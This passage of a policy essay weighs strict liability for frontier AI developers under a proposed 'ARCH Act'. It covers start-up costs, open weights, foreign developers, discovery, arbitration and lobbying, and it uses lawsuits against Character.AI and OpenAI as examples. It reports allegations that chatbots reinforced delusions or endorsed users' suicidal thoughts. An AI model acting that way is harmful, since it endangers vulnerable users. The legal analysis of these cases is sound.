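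A newer study by Galasso and Luo, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, is more reassuring. The damage from lawsuits over one type of medical device did not spread to other types, and companies did not slow their patenting. The lawsuits seem to have led them to develop safer devices. Liability appears to harm innovation most when it falls on a supplier that has little to gain from staying in the market and can't make the final product safer.

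### Clauses that move the cost

Who pays depends largely on the details of the statute. The ARCH Act's computing threshold spares most start-ups, but a developer that matched a larger rival's model while staying just below the threshold would also avoid the $180 million that the rival must allow for with each release. Because one very large training run also brings a company's smaller models under the law, a growing company might delay that run solely for legal reasons. Limiting liability to the richest developers would be worse, because a developer's lack of money does not make its model less dangerous.

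Exempting the businesses that deploy models helps small companies in court, as the Future of Life Institute intends. But the implant makers' experience suggests that small companies would still bear some of the burden, because developers would raise prices or refuse to sell to them.

The ARCH Act's ban on contracts that make customers reimburse the developer could make developers refuse customers more often. Many of the suppliers that kept selling to implant makers demanded a promise of reimbursement and proof that the buyer could pay. A small implant maker would have struggled to provide this, but it could try. Under the Act, a developer couldn't accept such a promise from a start-up even if the start-up had bought insurance to back it. A better clause would ban these promises by default but allow them when the customer carries insurance for the particular risk it adds. A start-up that worked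 with power stations could then reassure its supplier, while start-ups with ordinary uses would keep the ban's protection.

Joint and several liability makes rich companies wary of poor partners. If a smaller developer caused 90% of a $20 billion disaster by fine-tuning a larger developer's model badly, but could pay only $1 billion, the larger developer would have to pay the other $19 billion. Companies that share the cost of cleaning up polluted land have the same problem. *De Minimis Settlement Under Superfund* (1992), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the federal agency that studies administrative procedure, explains that when some companies have disappeared or gone bankrupt, the remaining ones bear a disproportionate share.

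The rule is good for victims, but the larger developer would rather license its model to a company with $50 billion than to one with $1 billion, even if the smaller company's engineers were more careful. Requiring the smaller company to insure its own share of the liability would reduce this preference, if insurers price the policy fairly.

### Open weights as a check on concentration

Critics of strict liability can argue that it would do the most damage to openly published models, which are the strongest check on the largest developers. A start-up that downloads a model's weights doesn't depend on a large company's prices or permission. If the supplier withdraws, as DuPont did, the start-up still has its copy. If fewer models were published, more businesses would depend on the few companies that sell access.

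Liability burdens companies that publish model weights more than those that sell access. Suppose each approach is expected to cause $50 million of harm a year. A company with five million paying customers can cover this by raising each customer's yearly bill by $10, but a company that gives its model away has no customers to charge. The companies most likely to keep publishing weights would be those rich enough to absorb the expense as part of a wider strategy and those with so little money that they have little to lose from a damages award.

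Published models give large companies more competition, but the people who benefit are often not the people who get hurt. If criminals use a downloaded model to poison a city's water, the residents suffer the harm while everyone else gets cheaper software. A government that wants published models as a check on large companies could pay developers to publish but keep them liable, so that they still have a reason to remove dangerous abilities first. Subsidising publication is easier than subsidising a chatbot's individual answers, because publication is a single decision that officials can see. However, officials could easily favour the companies that lobby them best.

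A liability law can also unintentionally encourage developers to publish their weights. In a statement to the Senate, the Institute for Law & AI warned that penalising developers when someone steals their weights, without restricting publication, would give them a reason to publish, because published weights can't be stolen. The ARCH Act may have this flaw, because it limits liability for published weights to foreseeable harm within five years but sets no such limit for stolen weights. The incentive would be strongest for small companies, because a $200 million security programme would cost the smaller developer 20% of its assets and the larger one 0.2%.

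The institute suggests either pairing strict liability with a safe harbour that developers could apply for, or limiting strict liability to the largest developers, which can afford good security. A safe harbour for companies that meet a security standard seems better, because it would reward good security, whereas exempting small companies would leave their model weights no safer than before.

### Developers that a court cannot reach

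A foreign developer with no American assets is in the same position as a company with no money, because victims might win a judgment against it and never collect. If it released the model in the example, it would expect to pay nothing, while the larger American developer would expect to pay $180 million. The foreign developer could therefore charge less, or publish a model that an American company had held back.

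The implant study offers some evidence that business can move abroad in this way. Foreign implant makers had better access to foreign polymer suppliers, and American companies' implant patents fell even relative to theirs. The comparison is useful because both groups faced the same fears about implants among patients. But switching to a foreign AI model can be much easier than finding a new polymer, particularly when a business only has to download the model.

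A statute can require a foreign company to hold insurance or deposit money before it sells access in the United States, but it can't impose this condition on a company that only publishes weights from abroad. In that case, the law could hold the American business that deploys the model liable, much as European product law holds an importer liable when the manufacturer is outside the European Union. The ARCH Act instead exempts deployers and cloud providers, even if the developer is beyond the reach of American courts. Exempting them only when victims can sue the developer would close this gap. It would also deprive start-ups of a cheap alternative, because they would have to insure against a foreign model's failures themselves.

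### Telling entrenchment from the exit of unsafe firms

If small developers leave the market after a strict liability law passes, their exit may have shielded large developers from competition or kept some dangerous models from the public. The number of companies isn't enough to tell which happened. Hamilton showed that small firms can multiply for reasons unrelated to evading liability, and a new company may be a large developer's subsidiary.

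An observer should first compare the companies that left the market with those that stayed. When Texas required oil drillers to obtain private cover, the companies with the worst records were the ones that left, which is what a good rule should achieve. If AI developers with good safety tests and few incidents leave just as often as careless ones, the law is probably driving companies out because they are small. This comparison requires test results from before the law takes effect, so a legislature should arrange for someone to collect them in advance.

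Insurance prices would provide a second sign. Insurers should charge two developers similar rates for models that perform equally well on safety tests. A small company might reasonably pay somewhat more, because it has less of its own money at stake. But if it paid five times as much, or couldn't get a policy at all, the mandate would be protecting its larger rivals. Another warning sign would be large developers buying safe small companies shortly after those companies failed to find insurance.

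Customer prices can also help show whether companies face enough competition. If liability adds an expected $180 million to the cost of each release, prices should rise enough to cover roughly that amount. A rise that brought in $1 billion, and persisted after years with few claims, would suggest that the remaining companies faced too little competition.

Fewer bankruptcies or accidents would not be enough to show that the law was worthwhile. *Solvency Regulation*, an older study of American insurance companies, found that minimum capital rules reduced failures only by keeping out small, relatively risky firms. The companies that did enter failed as often as before. Whether the rules did any good depended on what customers lost when the small firms stayed out, and the same test applies to an asset requirement for AI developers. Incidents could become rarer only because fewer companies release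 models, with the remaining developers no more careful than before. The law would have changed how developers work if each developer's models caused fewer incidents for the same amount of use.

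## Whether liability makes AI companies answerable

Some supporters of strict liability would want it even if it changed neither the number of AI companies nor the prices they charge. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* describes the past 25 years of Big Tech as a story of companies imposing costs on others without properly accounting for them. Payment alone wouldn't resolve that complaint, because a company can pay for the harm it causes and still make every important decision in private.

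### What a lawsuit can force

Someone injured by a model can sue without an official's permission, and the company has to respond however good its relations with the government are. A regulator, by contrast, may choose to leave a company alone. In September 2026, AI executives signed a White House commitment to safety that President Trump called "morally binding", as Roll Call reported, but nobody can enforce a moral commitment in court.

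A lawsuit can also force a company to disclose information. During discovery, the stage before trial in American courts, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. That information can matter to people outside the case. Ramakrishnan cites research on the car industry that found private lawyers' investigations had helped bring about recalls.

Bad publicity can cost a company far more than the judgment does. If a family won $10 million from a developer with $100 billion in assets, the award would take 0.01% of those assets. If documents from the case drove away enough customers to lower the company's market value by 2%, its owners would lose another $2 billion.

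Jacob and Shapira argue in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* that bad news damages a company only if it reaches enough people, comes from a source they trust and leads them to blame the company instead of bad luck. Courts help meet all three conditions, because reporters follow trials and the public tends to believe evidence given under oath. But a business that has built its products on one developer's model and has few alternatives may stay with that developer whatever it learns.

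### What the chatbot cases have produced

The first prominent test was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had been talking to one of Character.AI's chatbots, which play fictional characters. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 the federal judge declined to accept this argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims proceed, including some against Google. Garcia could pursue her product liability claim over the app's design, but not over the ideas the chatbot expressed.

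At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what Character.AI had done, and no jury ever decided that question. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reported that the defendants agreed "in principle" in January 2026 to settle several families' suits. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not available.

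The suits against OpenAI are larger and slower. Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025. By February 2026 a California court had consolidated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In August the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the cases, which also name Microsoft as a defendant (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In October OpenAI faced 13 new complaints in two days, eight of them from state attorneys general (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

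Much of what the public has learned from these cases about OpenAI's conduct is allegation. The Raine complaint alleges that the company moved the launch of its GPT-4o model to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by one day, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing. A complaint from December 2025 adds that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. The families made these claims when they filed their suits, before discovery could have produced any evidence, so the claims show that lawsuits spread damaging information but not yet that they uncover it.

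Both companies changed their products while the suits were pending. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 that November. The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but both companies also faced questions from regulators and a lot of bad press, much of it prompted by the lawsuits.

Strict liability would remove some of the defences AI companies use. After a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's defence that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A strict liability statute could make both points irrelevant. But OpenAI has also invoked the constitutional right to free speech. In Law360's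 *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a widow suing over the same attack disputes that this right protects the company. No statute can abolish the free speech defence, so it could become more important as the others disappear.

### Arbitration and secret settlements

Many technology companies' terms of service require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one person at a time. If a chatbot's bad tax advice cost ten million users $20 each, the total loss would be $200 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $20. A class action could combine the claims, but these terms usually forbid class actions.

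An arbitration clause generally binds only people who accepted it. Residents who lose power because a model attacked the grid have not agreed to one, so arbitration is a much smaller obstacle for victims of a catastrophe than for ordinary customers. Courts also limit who can enforce these clauses. In an antitrust case, a federal judge in California refused to let Microsoft force ChatGPT users' claims into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

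Secret settlements are harder to prevent because both sides gain from them. A company will pay extra for silence, and a family that needs the money has little reason to refuse. People who might have learned something from the case lose out. Jacob and Shapira still wouldn't ban these agreements, because companies would then settle before anyone had filed a complaint. They consider compulsory arbitration worse than a secret settlement. Reporters often search court records for a cluster of complaints about one doctor or product, and a case that goes straight to arbitration leaves no complaint to find. Garcia's settlement was confidential, but other families' lawyers could still read her public complaint.

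Jacob and Shapira also propose disclosing sealed information under certain conditions. Their example is a maker of toddler car seats that settles secretly with one family, then faces a second and a third suit over the same defect. A drafter could adapt this to AI by requiring developers to file every settlement with a regulator, which would publish the facts once several claims pointed to the same flaw.

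Companies find it hard to keep a case quiet by settling when there are many victims or defendants. In January 2026, Snap and TikTok settled a case about social media addiction shortly before the trial (Associated Press, *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial*, 2026), but Meta and YouTube still faced the jury. After a blackout with a million victims, a developer would have to settle with all of them to avoid a public trial.

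### Winning without proving misconduct

In the 1990s, when several countries were reconsidering their malpractice laws, doctors' organisations lobbied for strict liability, even though it would have made doctors easier to sue. Jacob and Shapira argue that they did so because insurance pays damages but can't repair a doctor's reputation. In a negligence case, the patient's lawyers have to show what the doctor did wrong and what a competent colleague would have done. Under strict liability, they only have to show that the treatment caused the injury, so future patients learn little about whether to go elsewhere.

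Strict liability might also help a developer avoid scrutiny of its decisions. After a $20 billion blackout, a negligence trial would examine which tests the developer had skipped and who had decided to skip them. Under the ARCH Act, the trial would mostly be about whether the model caused the blackout. If the developer admitted that it did and offered to pay, the judge would have much less reason to make its engineers testify. A hospital choosing an AI supplier would then know that the model had been involved in the blackout, but not whether a competitor's model would have done better.

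The lack of detail also affects who does risky work. Jacob and Shapira predict that under strict liability the best doctors would avoid high-risk patients, because outsiders couldn't tell an unavoidable death from a careless one. The worst doctors would accept those patients because they would have little reputation to lose. Careful AI developers might leave work for power stations and hospitals to careless developers for the same reason. Jacob and Shapira therefore think negligence may suit some new technologies, such as self-driving cars, better than strict liability.

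Ramakrishnan agrees that the information is valuable but gives two reasons not to make victims of a clear malfunction produce it. It is arguably wrong to make an injured person with a good claim bear extra cost and risk so that the public can learn something. And the prospect of punitive damages still gives lawyers a reason to look for misconduct.

This is a defence of the malfunction rule within negligence law, and only part of it supports strict liability. The moral argument depends on the developer probably having been careless, which is fair to assume after a clear malfunction but not after every disaster. The argument about lawyers' incentives also applies to strict liability, but only to a limited extent. If a $1 trillion disaster has already bankrupted the developer, proving misconduct gets the victims no more of its money, so their lawyers have little financial reason to look for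 it.

A disaster on that scale would certainly lead to official inquiries, so the facts might come out in other ways. A $2 billion accident is more worrying, because a wealthy developer could pay at once and disclose nothing. A strict liability law should therefore require an independent investigation with published findings after every event it covers, even if the developer accepts liability on the first day.

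### What the opioid lawsuits achieved

Litigation over opioid painkillers exposed a great deal, but only after many years. In 2007 an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug, but Purdue kept selling it. Over roughly the next decade, the Sackler family, which owned Purdue, took about $11 billion out of the company. When thousands of claims pushed Purdue into bankruptcy in 2019, that money was no longer in the company for victims to collect.

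A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses lawsuits against the company, including discovery. In Purdue Pharma's bankruptcy, the Sacklers, who had not gone bankrupt themselves, offered up to $6 billion in return for permanent protection from opioid suits, even by people who had not agreed to the deal. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that bankruptcy law doesn't allow this. In November 2025, a judge approved a new deal worth about $7.4 billion. Victims who reject it can still sue the family, and Purdue has to make tens of millions of documents public.

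Solvent companies have tried to use bankruptcy too. Johnson & Johnson moved claims that its talcum powder caused cancer into a subsidiary, which then filed for bankruptcy. Courts rejected the manoeuvre three times, but each attempt delayed the victims' cases.

A frontier developer's owners could likewise take money out of the company before a disaster, or use a subsidiary's bankruptcy to stop inquiries afterward. A statute could let victims recover large dividends paid in the previous five years and require the independent investigation to continue regardless of the bankruptcy.

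The social media cases have moved faster. A federal court combined them in 2022, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) notes that two state courts reached verdicts against social media companies in March 2026. Meta settled with states in August. Four years is quick for litigation on this scale, but a frontier developer will have replaced its models several times in that period.

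### Making executives answer

Shareholders bear the cost of a judgment, while the person who approved the release may lose nothing. Under ordinary tort law, corporate officers are liable for wrongs they personally commit or direct, but not merely for holding the job. Altman could therefore be personally liable if, as alleged, he overruled his safety staff. Several families have sued both him and the company, and so has Florida, as a video linked from CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* indicates.

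Garcia also sued Character.AI's two founders, who joined the settlement. Because its terms are secret, outsiders can't tell whether either of them paid anything.

Strict liability does little to hold executives personally responsible. If victims don't have to prove carelessness, they have less reason to find out who made the decision. Making the chief executive strictly liable, as the ARCH Act might do by accident, would mean that a disaster ruins even a chief executive who had insisted on every precaution. Companies can also usually reimburse their officers or insure them, so personal liability has little effect unless the law forbids both. Even then, the penalties may be too small to change executives' decisions. With a 1% chance of disaster, a $10 million penalty costs an executive $100,000 on average, which could easily be less than the bonus for releasing a model on time.

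Criminal liability, unlike civil liability, can carry the threat of prison. In spring 2026 Florida began a criminal investigation of OpenAI over advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave the suspect in a university shooting, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Most serious crimes require proof of what the defendant knew or intended, which is hard to establish in a large company. Under American food and drug law, however, courts can convict an executive who had the authority to prevent a violation, even without proof that the executive knew about it. Three Purdue executives pleaded guilty on this basis in 2007. They paid $34.5 million between them, and none went to prison.

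A similar rule could work for AI if it covered only duties that an executive can be sure of fulfilling, such as completing required tests before release, preserving logs and reporting incidents truthfully. It should not cover the disaster itself, which may happen despite everything the executive did. The law would also have to require staff to put their safety objections in writing. Otherwise, executives could protect themselves by making sure nobody sent them any.

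### Harms that nobody can sue over

Some of the power people worry about causes no injury a court would recognise. If millions of students stop thinking for themselves because a chatbot does it for them, no single student can prove a loss. State attorneys general can fill part of this gap because they sue on the public's behalf. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the October complaints against OpenAI cover damage to critical thinking and the collection of children's data as well as deaths. The complaints mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading people about how safe its products were. Iowa added a separate claim about the company's tests of autonomous agents. The complaints also quote OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face break-in.

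Lawsuits brought by states depend on elected officials, so they lack the main advantage of private lawsuits. But they don't need a victim who can afford a lawyer, and an arbitration clause between a company and its users generally doesn't bind a state.

People also cannot easily use the courts to stop a release they fear. The lawyers consulted for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were sceptical of such suits. Federal courts generally require an injury that has already happened or is about to, and a 1% chance of disaster shared by everyone is unlikely to qualify. Liability can make a developer explain a release afterwards, but it does not give the people at risk a vote on it beforehand.

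### Lobbying over liability

Companies that fear lawsuits also try to change the law. When California debated its frontier AI bill in 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic asked for a version that relied more on liability after harm occurs. The governor vetoed the bill.

In 2026 OpenAI went further and backed Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the proposal to shield developers that publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. PPC Land calls this a shift because OpenAI had mostly opposed restrictive bills until then. According to Fortune (2026), the shield would apply when a model kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, including when it helps someone make a biological or nuclear weapon.

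These thresholds are nearly the same as the ARCH Act's, but they have the opposite effect. A careless developer whose model destroyed $900 million of property could owe the full amount under ordinary negligence law. If the damage reached $1.1 billion, the developer would owe nothing under the Illinois bill unless it had been reckless or had intended the harm. The precaution against the $20 billion disaster is worth $100 million to a developer that must pay for the damage, but under the bill it would be worth nothing to one that was merely careless. There seems to be no good reason to remove liability where the damage is greatest. The strongest argument is that the threat of ruin might keep useful models off the market, but a cap or a government insurance scheme would deal with that without leaving victims unpaid.

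Anthropic opposed the bill, and one of its executives called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The company supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261. But opposing immunity is much easier than accepting strict liability, and the liability Anthropic proposed in 2024 was based on fault.

OpenAI's position in Washington is less specific. Altman declined to attend Senator Hawley's September hearing on AI agents. A spokesperson told Roll Call that the company wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". That phrase could describe a law that imposes strict liability or one that replaces liability, so legislators should ask which legal claims the law would preserve before they count such a statement as support.

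### One rule for everyday harms and catastrophes

The ARCH Act would not change the law for the family of a child who died after talking to a chatbot, unless the same developer's models contributed to 100 deaths within a year. A parent in that position has good reason to find the Act disappointing. A rule limited to catastrophes could let legislators say they had made AI companies accountable while changing nothing for the people who are suing those companies.

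A single liability rule for all AI harms, large and small, also has practical advantages. Catastrophes are rare, so a law that applies only to them might go unused for years, and judges would first have to interpret it after a catastrophe. Smaller cases arise every month and give courts practice with AI evidence. They can also reveal habits that make catastrophes more likely. A company that shortens its tests to release a model a day before a competitor will probably also shorten its tests of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons.

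Ramakrishnan also points out that it is hard to decide which capabilities a law should single out as dangerous. If a model that can attack infrastructure by itself is abnormally dangerous, it is unclear whether one that finds flaws in complicated code, or only in simple code, is too. These models differ in how much risk they add, which a court would weigh in a negligence case anyway. The ARCH Act mostly avoids this problem because it defines a catastrophe by the damage done, not by what the model can do, but as a result liability jumps suddenly at each threshold.

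The objection to a single strict rule is still that it would deprive people of benefits. Developers would make their models evasive about subjects such as depression, and courts would never hear from the people who lost useful answers.

The law can make companies answerable for both kinds of harm without applying one standard of liability. It could keep strict liability for catastrophes and clear malfunctions, and negligence for the rest, while requiring companies in every case to keep logs, disclose evidence and register settlements. A family in an ordinary chatbot case might still have to prove that the developer was careless, but it would have the same kinds of records to use as evidence as the victims of a blackout would.
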